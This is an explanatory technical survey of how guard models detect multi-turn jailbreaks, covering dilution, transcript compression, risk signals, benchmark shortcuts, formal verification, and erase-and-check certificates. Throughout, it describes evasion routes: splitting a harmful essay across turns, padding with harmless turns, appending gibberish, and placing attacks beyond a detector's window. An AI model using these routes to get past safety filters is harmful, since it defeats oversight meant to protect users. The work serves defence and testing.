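A guard model that reads the whole transcript can find harm that no single turn contains, such as a harmful essay split into five paragraphs across separate turns. One drawback is the amount of computation, which in a standard transformer, the type of neural network behind most guard models, grows with the square of the text's length because the network compares every token with every other. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each, which add up to 6,144 tokens and require about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer.

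Guard models also become less accurate as the text gets longer. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful texts in neutral Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guard models on the result, counting strict and loose settings separately. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the average miss rate rose from 24% to 75%, while the average false alarm rate hardly changed. The miss rate of Meta's Llama Guard 4 rose from 44.5% to 92.7%.

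Two things change when a text gets longer: there is more to read, and the harmful part makes up a smaller share of it. To separate them, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole length with copies of the harmful text. The miss rate then rose only from about 15% to 32%, so most of the loss came from dilution. They found a matching change inside six of the models, where the share of attention on the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier value. (Attention is the mechanism by which the network weights different parts of its input.)

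The problem starts well below 32,000 words. When Chen and colleagues used real chatbot conversations as the filler, six guard models missed 31% of the harmful texts at 250 words, 56% at 2,000 and 73% at 32,000. A tutoring session can easily reach 2,000 words. Each of these harmful texts was in one piece, and harm that an attacker spreads over many turns is probably even harder to find.

Earlier turns can also push the verdict towards "unsafe". *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used Llama Guard 4 to judge replies to users who kept pursuing a harmful aim. It notes that the increasingly adversarial context may influence scores based on the full conversation, and compares them with turn-by-turn scores as an initial check. Some of this influence is desirable in a filter, because the context may reveal what a request is for. But if a pupil asks for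 a full essay and later asks an innocent question about dates, the filter could block the innocent question too.

Chen and colleagues tested a simple remedy for dilution: cut the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, judge each piece alone and block if any piece is unsafe. With real conversations as filler, this raised the models' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 47 to 71 out of 100. But the filter then loses most of the benefit of having the transcript. It can still find a harmful passage in a long conversation, but it can't find an essay whose paragraphs lie in different pieces.

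The detector by Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler keeps some of the connections between messages. A first network turns each message into a short numerical summary. A second network reads the summaries in order and can look up individual words in any message. On 14,038 conversations, the detector missed 7.9% of attacks and had about half the false alarm rate of Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative they tried. It reads only the last 24 messages (twelve turns if user and model alternate) and at most 256 tokens of each, so an attacker can hide part of the attack outside these limits.

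### Shortening the transcript first

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) shortens the conversation before the guard model reads it. The method removes the assistant's replies and lists the user's messages, each marked with a hyphen or a number. This cut the average conversation from about 3,200 tokens to 173. Kim trained three guard models on full conversations and on lists, and tested them on 2,037 attacks from a public benchmark. The table shows the share of attacks they caught, averaged over three training runs.

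| Guard model | Full conversation | List with hyphens | List with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% |

Kim's main result is that Qwen3Guard's detection rate rose from 54.9% on full conversations to 93.8% on compressed ones with hyphens. The rise is hard to attribute to compression, because the same messages with numbers in place of hyphens gave 33.6%. The 54.9% baseline is also odd, because it was identical in all three runs while every other result varied. Nemotron had the best detection overall, using the full conversation. Kim gives no false alarm rate for this benchmark, and a filter that blocks everything would catch every attack. On a smaller set of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations, Llama Guard 3 with hyphens caught 98% of attacks with 1.1%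 false alarms, so its failure on the larger benchmark may come from attacks unlike those it saw in training.

Dropping the replies also breaks the rule that the filter should read everything the model reads. If the pupil writes "yes, the second one" and "now a bit longer", the list doesn't show what she received. One advantage is that forged assistant turns can't influence the filter. They can still influence the model, though, and the filter's input then doesn't show why the model complied. Kim acknowledges the loss of context and did not test attackers who know about the compression.

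### Three signals of accumulating risk

Mishra and colleagues, whose definition of accumulating risk requires a function that can detect the violation from the history, built one from three signals.

The drift signal measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's stated aim. A small model turns the aim and a summary of the conversation at turn $t$ into lists of numbers, $\mathbf{e}_0$ and $\mathbf{e}_t$, that represent their meaning. The signal is

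$$S_1(t) = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_0, \mathbf{e}_t),$$

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction.

The information signal, $S_2$, measures how much the replies have revealed about each person, organisation or place. Every detail has a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. The program adds up the weights of the details revealed about a person, multiplies the total by the square of the share of their details revealed so far, and divides the result by its maximum possible value. Suppose a company's chatbot can reveal four equally sensitive details about the winner of its staff prize. The signal is $(1/4)^3$, or about 0.02, after one detail, 0.13 after two, 0.42 after three and 1 after all four. Each further detail adds more to the signal because it narrows down who the winner can be.

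The compliance signal, $S_3$, rises as the model refuses less often. The program searches for typical refusal phrases and fits a straight line through the last six turns. Mishra and colleagues point out that the signal can't react until this six-turn window has filled, so it lags the start of the decline in refusals by at least six turns.

The simplest combination is a weighted sum, $0.35\,\tilde S_1 + 0.45\,S_2 + 0.20\,\tilde S_3$, where the tildes mark signals rescaled to between 0 and 1. Another is a small trained neural network that takes the three signals and five other numbers, such as the length of the reply, as input turn by turn.

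To test these detectors, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 sessions of eight turns each. Half are harmful and fall into three types: fragmentation, gradual pressure on the model to comply, and piecing together personal information. The other half are harmless counterparts on the same topics. The main measure is the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 for guessing).

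| Detector | Synthetic sessions | Reworded synthetic sessions | Human-derived sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| Small neural network | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | not given | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | not given | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The two guard models read the full transcript. Their figures for reworded sessions come from a larger set of 2,000 sessions, which includes two more types of attack.

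The weighted sum is barely better than guessing on the synthetic sessions. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful sessions, it flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. Much of the failure comes from the sessions about personal information, where the harmless counterparts discuss historical figures such as Marie Curie. The replies in these harmless sessions mention more names and places than those in the harmful ones, so their information signal is higher.

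### What near-perfect scores show

Further tests by Mishra and colleagues show that the neural network achieved its 0.993 partly by recognising the 75 fixed templates the generator had used to build the sessions. When a language model reworded the templates and the researchers repeated the training and testing, the network's score fell to 0.829. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 with both the original and the reworded templates.

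They also tested the network on each of three types of attack after training it on the other two. It scored 1.000 on gradual pressure, 0.447 on fragmentation and 0.000 on personal information. A score of 0.000 means that the network ranked every harmful session of that type below every harmless one. When they trained it on four types and tested it on a fifth, the average score was 0.628. A school that trained such a detector on the ways students got essays from a model last year would have little reason to trust it on a new method.

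Language models that had never seen the benchmark did almost perfectly when they read the full transcripts. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, reached 1.000 on both versions. The harmful sessions are therefore easy to tell from their twins when read in full. But Mishra and colleagues' comparison includes no guard model that judges each turn alone, so it can't show whether such a filter would miss these sessions or how much of the guard models' success is due to memory.

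The human-derived set contains 972 three-turn conversations. The 750 harmful ones come from CoSafe, a collection of attacks in which later messages refer back to earlier ones, and the 222 harmless ones come from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two guard models did equally well on synthetic sessions, but on this set Llama Guard 3 fell from 0.996 to 0.695 while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997.

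The small network, trained only on synthetic sessions, reached an area under the curve of 0.919 on the human-derived set. It scored 0.829 on the reworded synthetic sessions, so the human-derived set may be easier. Its harmful and harmless conversations come from different collections, and a detector could partly separate them by style or topic. The area under the curve also doesn't determine where to set the threshold. At the threshold Mishra and colleagues had set on the synthetic sessions, the network caught only 20.7% of the human-derived attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations.

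### When counting turns is enough

All conversations in the human-derived set have three turns so that the number of turns can't reveal which group a conversation belongs to. In the published collection of CoSafe conversations, each of the 750 gradual attacks has three turns, and each of the 1,050 comparison conversations has one. A rule that labels every conversation with more than one turn as gradual escalation would therefore separate those groups perfectly without using any of the text.

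Any score that tends to rise with length benefits from this. The weighted sum reached 0.9999 on the CoSafe data, but it fell to 0.083, far below random guessing, when Mishra and colleagues compared the same attacks with 132 harmless three-turn ShareGPT conversations. People in harmless conversations often change the subject, which raises the drift signal, while an attacker may stick to one topic. In a separate check, the threshold set on CoSafe also flagged all 120 harmless conversations.

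Another problem with CoSafe's comparison group is that many of its one-turn conversations are direct attacks. A filter should block these too, but a test that treats them as negatives counts each block as an error. GPT-4o-mini scored perfectly on the synthetic sessions but only 0.659 on CoSafe, lower than the rule that counts turns.

A tester can look for such shortcuts by checking whether a trivial rule, based on the number of turns, the number of words or the topic of the first message, can separate the harmful conversations from the harmless ones. If one can, a detector's good score on the same data doesn't show that it recognises harm. Matching the conversations by length removes only one shortcut, so the harmless ones should also cover the same topics, come from similar users and include some from people like the history teacher, whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

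### Measures for a whole session

Hu and colleagues define the turn of the first alarm as

$$\hat t = \min\{t : p_t \ge \tau\},$$

where $p_t$ is the risk score after turn $t$ and $\tau$ is the threshold. If the score never reaches the threshold, $\hat t$ is infinite. Turns to detection is the distance from the turn where the attack begins to $\hat t$. But an alarm can come soon after the attack begins and still be too late. If the eight-turn attack in the running-score example yields a finished essay at turn 5, the alarm at turn 6 doesn't prevent it. A test should therefore record the turn on which each attack succeeds as well as the turn on which it begins.

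The average delay can mislead because it leaves out attacks the filter never detected, so a filter that misses every slow attack can still have a short average. Reporting the share of attacks caught by each turn avoids this problem. Where the count starts also matters. Mishra and colleagues report 1.83 turns for their network, but they describe this in one place as turns left before the end of the session and in another as turns left before the attack begins. Only the first description fits an attack detected while under way.

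Testers also have to count false alarms per conversation, using conversations of realistic length. With the original settings, the running score raises no false alarm on the history teacher in an eight-turn test but interrupts her at turn 12 in real use. Mishra and colleagues' harmless twins all have eight turns, so they can't reveal false alarms that appear only later. For a running score, testers can also report the average number of harmless turns between false alarms.

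Finally, the tester should choose the threshold on one set of data before testing the filter on another. The network variant that ignores attack types flagged all of 1,000 harmless ShareGPT conversations at a threshold of 0.476. At 0.492 it flagged none of them and still caught every harmful session in the synthetic test set. Mishra and colleagues recommend 0.492, but they chose it on the same 1,000 conversations. New harmless conversations that score only slightly higher could bring back many of the false alarms.

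A tester can measure what memory contributes by running one classifier on the same conversations twice, once with the history and once without it. Developers can also use both versions together, so that the application blocks a turn whenever either version flags it. The combination catches every attack that either version would have caught in time, and its false alarm rate is at most the sum of theirs. This would protect against dilution, where the classifier overlooks a plainly harmful message in a long transcript, because each message is also checked on its own.

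## Can the neural classifier inside a filter be verified?

A test covers only conversations that someone has collected or invented. Verifying a classifier means proving that it gives the right verdict on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has written yet. Such a proof would limit part of $P(E)$, the probability that the filter allows content that the policy forbids. Researchers can currently prove such statements for very small networks, the last layer of large ones, and attacks that only add words to a message the filter already blocks. These proofs don't cover a harmful request that an attacker spreads over a conversation.

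### What a verifier does

A neural network turns a message into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and computes a score from them. A verifier is a program that takes the network, a region of possible inputs and a property, such as "the score is above 0.5", and tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region. The region usually contains infinitely many points, so the verifier can't test them one by one.

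In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) distinguish complete verifiers, which always give a definite answer, from incomplete ones, which may return "unknown". Complete verifiers translate the network into a system of constraints and search it for a counterexample. This takes far too long for a large transformer, so most work on transformers uses incomplete verifiers, which calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each number in the network can take.

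Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and a network computes $x$ and $1-x$ separately and then adds them. The sum is always 1. A verifier that stores only the range of each number gets 0 to 1 for both, so its range for the sum is 0 to 2. That bound is sound, because the true value lies within it, but loose. If the property is "the sum is above 0.9", the verifier returns "unknown" although the property holds.

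### Why the bounds loosen with depth

The next layer starts from a range that is already too wide, so the error grows with each layer. Better verifiers store bounds that are linear functions of the input. They get this sum right because $x$ cancels out, but they still lose precision wherever the network applies a non-linear function.

Attention is especially difficult to verify because it multiplies numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another, and both can change when the message changes. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proved that finding the exact worst case for a single attention head, one of the units that perform this multiplication, is NP-hard when each number representing a token can vary within a fixed range, even with only two tokens. No known method therefore solves every case efficiently. Ataei also showed that the usual bounds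 are loose because, for the nonlinear part of the computation, they add up the worst case of every operation, even if no single input can cause them all at once.

On GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, Ataei's bounds were tighter than the usual ones on every attention head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But they are slow to compute. The calculation took a median of 382 seconds for one head and a text of 13 tokens, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads.

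*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) measured the effect of depth on small networks that classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The verifier calculated how far one word of a review could move in any direction in embedding space without changing the classification. The table gives averages over ten reviews.

| Layers | Distance to the nearest word that changes the verdict | Distance proved safe with straight-line bounds | Distance proved safe with simple ranges |
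|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 0.00031 |
| 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 0.00000022 |
| 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 0.0000000007 |

As the networks got deeper, the nearest harmful substitution stayed about the same distance away, so the deeper networks were no easier to fool in this way. But the share of that distance that the verifier could prove safe fell from 48% to 7%.

Verifiers have improved since then, and their developers compete every year on standard problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the latest contest. For transformers, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, proved safe distances up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method did. But they write that the field "still remains at a very early stage". Their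 deepest networks had six layers, while Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the size many filters use, has 32. They too let only one word vary, whereas a chatbot user chooses every word of every message.

### No formula for a harmful meaning

Even with a perfect verifier, someone has to specify the region of inputs to check. For images, a natural choice is every image whose pixels differ very slightly from the original, because a photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after such changes. Messages have no comparable region. "Write my essay" and "turn these notes into something I can hand in" make the same request in different words, but "check my essay" differs from the first by only one word and is allowed by a filter that blocks essay writing.

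The school would need a mathematical description of all messages that ask for an essay, and nobody has one. If the school had a program that could decide whether any message asks for an essay, it could use that program as the filter. Researchers instead define a region in embedding space that covers only some of the harmful messages. Messages with similar meanings tend to lie close together in this space.

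Most points in the regions that a verifier checks don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and sentences the embedding gap. A verifier can often prove that a network is correct on a small ball around one sentence, but that ball may contain no other sentence. A larger ball contains more sentences, but the proof fails more often.

A region can also contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues wanted to verify that a network recognises when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. A language model rephrased one such question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which asks something else. If this sentence lies in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies it.

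To fit the regions to real language, Casadio and colleagues generated variations of a sentence, computed their embeddings and drew a box around them, rotating it to fit more tightly. The boxes were easier to verify than the balls and contained more sentences that had not been used to draw them.

### A box around known harmful prompts

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to safety filters and avoided the problem of depth by verifying only the last layer. For each of 10,000 toxic prompts, they recorded the list of numbers, $x$, that reaches the classifier's last layer. They then treated each list as a point, drew a box around the points, and checked whether the classifier flags everything inside it.

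The last layer computes a weighted sum and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, always rises when $z$ rises, so the lowest score in the box is at the point with the lowest weighted sum. Each number contributes to the sum separately. To find the lowest sum, one takes the lower limit $l_i$ of every number with a positive weight and the upper limit $u_i$ of every number with a negative weight:

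$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b.$$

If $\sigma(z_{\min})$ is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. This test is exact and takes one pass through the list, even if it has thousands of entries.

For example, a layer might have two inputs, weights $(2, -1)$ and $b = 0$, with a box in which the first input lies between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.8. The lowest-scoring point in the box is $(0.5, 0.8)$, where the weighted sum is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.8 = 0.2$ and the score is 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the whole box. If one more harmful prompt extends the first input's range down to 0.3, the lowest-scoring point becomes $(0.3, 0.8)$, with a sum of $-0.2$ and a score of 0.45, so the classifier lets part of the box through.

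Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They tried one large box for each classifier and several smaller boxes around clusters of prompts. They used two thresholds: one that balanced misses against false alarms, and a lower one that caught all 100 harmful prompts in a test set. Every construction had a hole for every classifier at both thresholds.

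They also replaced the boxes with a Gaussian mixture, a probability distribution that describes the 10,000 points as one or more bell-shaped clouds. A formula then gives the share of the distribution that scores above the threshold. For example, if the weighted sums form a single bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 0.5 (a weighted sum of 0), the share is 84%.

| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Share above it | Lower threshold | Share above it | Lowest score of a known harmful prompt |
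|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 0.15 | 98% | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 0.80 | 80% | 0.003 |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 0.13 | 100% | 0.070 |

### What the failed boxes show

The last column shows why the large boxes failed. Each contains all 10,000 prompts, at least one of which scored below both thresholds. A box that contains a misclassified prompt has a hole by definition, so sorting the scores would have been enough to predict the result. Kezins and colleagues reasonably present the low scores as confirmation that the holes are real, but this also means that the proof found no error that an ordinary test would have missed. The smaller boxes are a less clear case, because the clustering method can leave outliers out of every cluster. Their holes may lie at points that no message produces, and Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't turn such a point back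 into text.

Also, some of the low scores may not be mistakes. In one of the two exchanges that Kezins and colleagues print, the user's message is a list of sexist remarks, and the reply is harmless chatter about articles from Philadelphia. A filter that judges the reply could reasonably let the exchange through.

A box without a hole would have been a stronger result, but it would have covered fewer new prompts than one might expect. The large box that Kezins and colleagues drew around 9,900 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of 100 new toxic prompts from the same collection. They conclude that the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a wide area. Much of the low coverage may come from the number of dimensions. On any one axis, a new point falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones with probability 2/9,901. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 axes, and if they were independent,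 a new point would fall inside the box on all of them only 44% of the time. For the 768 axes of the smallest GPT-2, the same calculation gives 86%, close to the 83% that Kezins and colleagues found for GPT-2.

A larger box would include more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones, and GPT-2's box already contained many harmless prompts. If a classifier provably flags everything in such a box, it also provably flags every harmless prompt inside, and each of those is a false alarm.

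The mixture percentages, by contrast, are averages over a fitted distribution. GPT-2's 90% doesn't mean that the classifier will flag 90% of what an attacker sends, because an attacker looks for prompts in the other 10%. The percentages also depend on how well bell-shaped distributions describe the prompts. At the lower threshold of 0.13, BERT's share rounds to 100%, yet one known harmful prompt scored 0.070. At the balanced threshold, BERT caught 86 of 100 harmful test prompts, while the mixture gives 55%. Counting how many of the 10,000 prompts score above the threshold would measure the same share without assuming any shape for the distribution.

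The proof also leaves out nearly the whole network. It covers only what happens once a message's numbers lie in the box, but the earlier layers determine whether they do, and an attacker who rewords a message changes their output. The data are also limited to toxic remarks in single exchanges. Kezins and colleagues trained the BERT and GPT-2 classifiers on at most 512 tokens at a time and the Llama classifier on at most 1,024, which is shorter than many tutoring sessions. One could draw a similar box around harmful conversations, but it would probably have to be even larger, because a conversation can become harmful in more ways than a single remark can.

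### Randomized smoothing

An older approach avoids both obstacles. It defines the set of inputs by the edits an attacker may make, so it needs no definition of meaning. It uses only the classifier's output labels, so the network's depth doesn't matter.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the best-known version, randomized smoothing, for images in 2019. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the majority verdict. A small change to the original barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies receives the majority verdict, no change smaller than

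$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 1.16. The program has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise is not well defined for words, because they are not continuous quantities. Smoothing methods for text instead randomly replace words with synonyms, mask them or delete them. SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes, protects the chatbot itself by changing random characters in copies of the prompt and combining the replies. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found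 that attack success instead declines gradually as more characters change. The assumption suits attacks that append a fragile string of gibberish, but not a pupil's request for "one more paragraph", which still works with three typing errors in it.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate designed specifically for safety filters. Suppose a filter blocks "Write my graded essay", but a pupil finds that it allows the same request with some gibberish added at the end. The paper's procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full message, then without the last token, then without the last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any of these texts, the procedure blocks the message.

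The proof takes one step. If the pupil added at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened texts is exactly her original request, and the filter blocks that. Kumar and colleagues state this for a whole distribution $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful prompts $P$, with an added string $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\text{erase-and-check}(P + \alpha)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d.$$

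Each function is 1 if it flags the text and 0 if it doesn't, so the procedure catches at least as large a share of the padded prompts as the filter catches of the plain ones. Kumar and colleagues measured the filter's share on plain prompts as 92% of 520 harmful prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% of 120 prompts with a smaller classifier, DistilBERT. The inequality is proved, but both percentages are measurements that hold for prompts like those in the test. If a pupil gets her request past the filter by rewording it rather than padding it, the certificate doesn't cover that request.

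Smoothing follows the majority of the copies, while erase-and-check blocks a message if even one shortened text is flagged. Kumar and colleagues showed that a majority vote over the same shortened texts can cover an added string of at most $d/2$ tokens. However, under erase-and-check a single wrong flag blocks a harmless message. This was rare with up to 20 tokens erased from the end, and the Llama 2 version still passed 97% of harmless prompts.

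The number of extra checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If all of them come at the end, the procedure needs $d$ extra checks. If they form one block anywhere in a message of $n$ tokens, it needs about $nd$. If the attacker may scatter them, the procedure has to try erasing every subset of up to $d$ tokens, and the number of checks grows as $n^d$. With DistilBERT and prompts averaging about 14 tokens, the time per prompt rose from 0.01 seconds with nothing erased to 28 seconds with up to six tokens erased.

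### Erasing turns instead of words

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that erase-and-check, SmoothLLM and related certificates apply to single turns. Erase-and-check extends to a whole transcript if it removes turns instead of tokens. The certificate would then guarantee that if the filter flags a short harmful conversation, it also flags that conversation with up to $k$ harmless turns inserted anywhere, which would protect against dilution by neutral text.

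For a conversation of $n$ turns, the number of texts to check, including the full transcript, is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}.$$

| Turns removed at most | 20-turn conversation | 50-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 51 |
| 2 | 211 | 1,276 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 20,876 |
| 5 | 21,700 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | 616,666 | about 13.4 billion |

At a hundredth of a second per check, 21,700 checks take about three and a half minutes, and 2.4 million take more than six hours. A guard model that reads long transcripts takes longer per check. The filter must also repeat the procedure at every turn, and earlier results save little work because 16,664 of the 21,700 texts at turn 20 contain the newest turn. Restricting the attacker to a single block of padding, up to five turns long, saves much more, reducing the 21,700 checks to 91.

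The procedure can also start from the harmful part and check every small group of turns. If the harm is contained in one turn, the procedure judges each of the 20 turns alone, as a turn-level filter does. If the harm needs two turns, checking every single turn and every pair takes 210 checks.

False alarms increase with the number of checks. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in 10,000, and the errors were independent, 21,700 checks would block 89% of harmless conversations. The texts overlap heavily, so the real figure would be lower, but some errors are systematic. For example, the history teacher who prepares model essays says in her first message that she is a teacher. Some of the shortened transcripts omit this message, so she looks like a pupil asking for essays.

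The model's replies cause another difficulty. To use the inequality, a tester has to know how often the filter flags the harmful turns on their own. But the model generated its replies in those turns with the padding in its context, and might have refused or answered differently without it. The tester therefore has to run padded attacks and remove the padding from the transcripts before measuring the filter on them, rather than run short attacks.

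### When no part is harmful alone

The certificate assumes that the transcript contains a smaller text that the filter would flag. Gradual escalation sometimes meets this condition because the final reply may contain the whole essay, which an output filter can classify without the earlier turns.

Erase-and-check gives no useful guarantee against fragmentation. If the pupil collects her essay one paragraph at a time over five turns, all five are necessary, so there is no padding to remove. In the inequality, $P$ is then the whole conversation and $\alpha$ is empty, so it guarantees only that erase-and-check flags the conversation at least as often as the filter does. If the filter misses the five paragraphs together, removing one leaves four, which look even less like an essay. Checking all of the more than one million subsets of a 20-turn conversation wouldn't help, because the filter has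 already passed the most incriminating one, which contains all five paragraphs.

Kumar and colleagues' filters would probably do badly on such fragments, because of a choice that kept false alarms low. They trained DistilBERT to classify shortened versions of harmless prompts as harmless, but not to classify shortened versions of harmful prompts as harmful, because, as they note, the shortened version may be harmless. They also instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" whenever a request was too short and incomplete.

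## Does a guarantee for one turn carry over to many?

Certificates such as erase-and-check apply to one input at a time, but an attacker can keep a conversation going for fifty turns. A guarantee for single turns carries over to a conversation only if it holds after every possible history. Even then, it weakens quickly as the conversation gets longer.

### Multiplying the turns

Let $E_t$ be the event that nothing harmful reaches the user at turn $t$. The probability that all $k$ turns are safe is a product of conditional probabilities:

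$$P(E_1 \cap \dots \cap E_k) = P(E_1)\,P(E_2 \mid E_1)\cdots P(E_k \mid E_1 \cap \dots \cap E_{k-1}).$$

If every factor is at least $p$, the product is at least $p^k$, even if the turns aren't independent. But the bound holds against an adaptive attacker only if each turn is safe with probability at least $p$, whatever the earlier turns contained and whatever the attacker sends next.

With $p = 0.95$, the bound is 0.60 for 10 turns, 0.36 for 20 and 0.08 for 50. To guarantee 90% safety, the application would need about 99.5% per turn for 20 turns and about 99.8% per turn for 50.

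Nobody can improve this bound without further assumptions. Yang Liu, Bin Chong and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* by considering a chatbot that has no memory. Each turn is safe with probability exactly $p$ regardless of the conversation, so all $k$ turns are safe with probability exactly $p^k$.

By the union bound, the chance that at least one turn fails is at most the sum of the turns' individual failure probabilities. At 5% per turn over 20 turns, that sum is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing, while multiplying the success probabilities still guarantees a 36% chance that no turn fails. At 0.1% per turn, both methods guarantee about 98%. The union bound has the advantage of requiring only the overall failure rate at each turn, averaged over whatever histories occur.

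Suppose 20 pupils each have a 20-turn conversation with the tutoring chatbot, and each gets one forbidden essay, all at different turns. The failure rate at every turn is 5%, yet all 20 conversations fail. Multiplying 0.95 by itself 20 times would wrongly suggest that 36% stay safe. That calculation assumes that 5% of the still-safe conversations fail at each turn, but here the one pupil who has no essay after turn 19 is certain to get it at turn 20. If one pupil got a forbidden essay at every turn and the others never did, the rate per turn would still be 5%, but 95% of the conversations would be safe.

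### Why fresh conversations give the wrong rate

A developer might send a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests, each in a new conversation, and find that 95% of the results are safe. This rate estimates $P(E_1)$ for those requests. The product also requires a lower bound on the probability that turn 14 is safe after an attacker has chosen the first thirteen turns to make it fail.

Later turns seem more dangerous. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns, found that models' safety scores stay stable for three or four turns and then fall sharply. A test of only the first three turns would miss this. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a training method for models that also accept images, attributes the decline to a combination of longer conversations, which make it harder for models to stay consistent, and attackers who adapt, which makes their later messages less obvious.

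Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, proved that good results on single-turn training examples don't by themselves limit the risk over $T$ turns. Two models can score identically on the examples even if one is safe at every turn of a conversation and the other is unsafe at every turn. As a counterpart to the product bound, they also showed that if the attacker can keep the chance of failure at $q$ or more on every turn until the first failure, the chance of at least one failure is at least $1-(1-q)^T$. With $q = 5\%$, that is at least 64% over 20 turns.

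They then worked out what would make single-turn training carry over:

$$\mathcal{R}_T \le \left[1 - \rho\left(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\right)\right]\mathcal{B} + L.$$

$\mathcal{R}_T$ is the expected number of unsafe turns under a given attack. $\mathcal{B}$ is the sum of the original model's probabilities of choosing an unsafe token at every risky position in the attacked conversations. A share $\rho$ of that total lies at positions that have a counterpart in the training data, where training cut the unsafe probability by a factor of at least $e^\Delta$. The term $\varepsilon$ allows for differences between a position and its counterpart, and $L$ is the extra risk at positions without a counterpart.

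If $\rho = 0.8$, $\Delta = 3$ (a twentyfold cut) and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bracket is 0.31 and the risk is at most $0.31\mathcal{B} + L$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.5 instead, the bracket is 1 and none of the training benefit carries over. The theorem is about a model's refusals, but a filter tested on single turns has the same problem. A tester can find $\rho$, $\varepsilon$ and $L$ only by examining multi-turn conversations, and the values hold only for the attack that produced those conversations.

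### False alarms accumulate too

If a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and the errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless conversation of 50 exchanges is

$$1 - 0.9995^{50} \approx 2.5\%.$$

The union bound gives nearly the same figure, $50 \times 0.05\% = 2.5\%$, and holds without independence.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) gives false alarm rates for three existing detectors on 1,805 harmless prompts, 1,000 of them from a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. The last two columns apply the formula to these rates.

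| Detector | False alarms per prompt | Over 20 exchanges | Over 50 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1.83% | 31% | 60% |
| GradSafe | 0.17% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| JBShield | 0.06% | 1.1% | 2.7% |

The last row rests on a single blocked prompt, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

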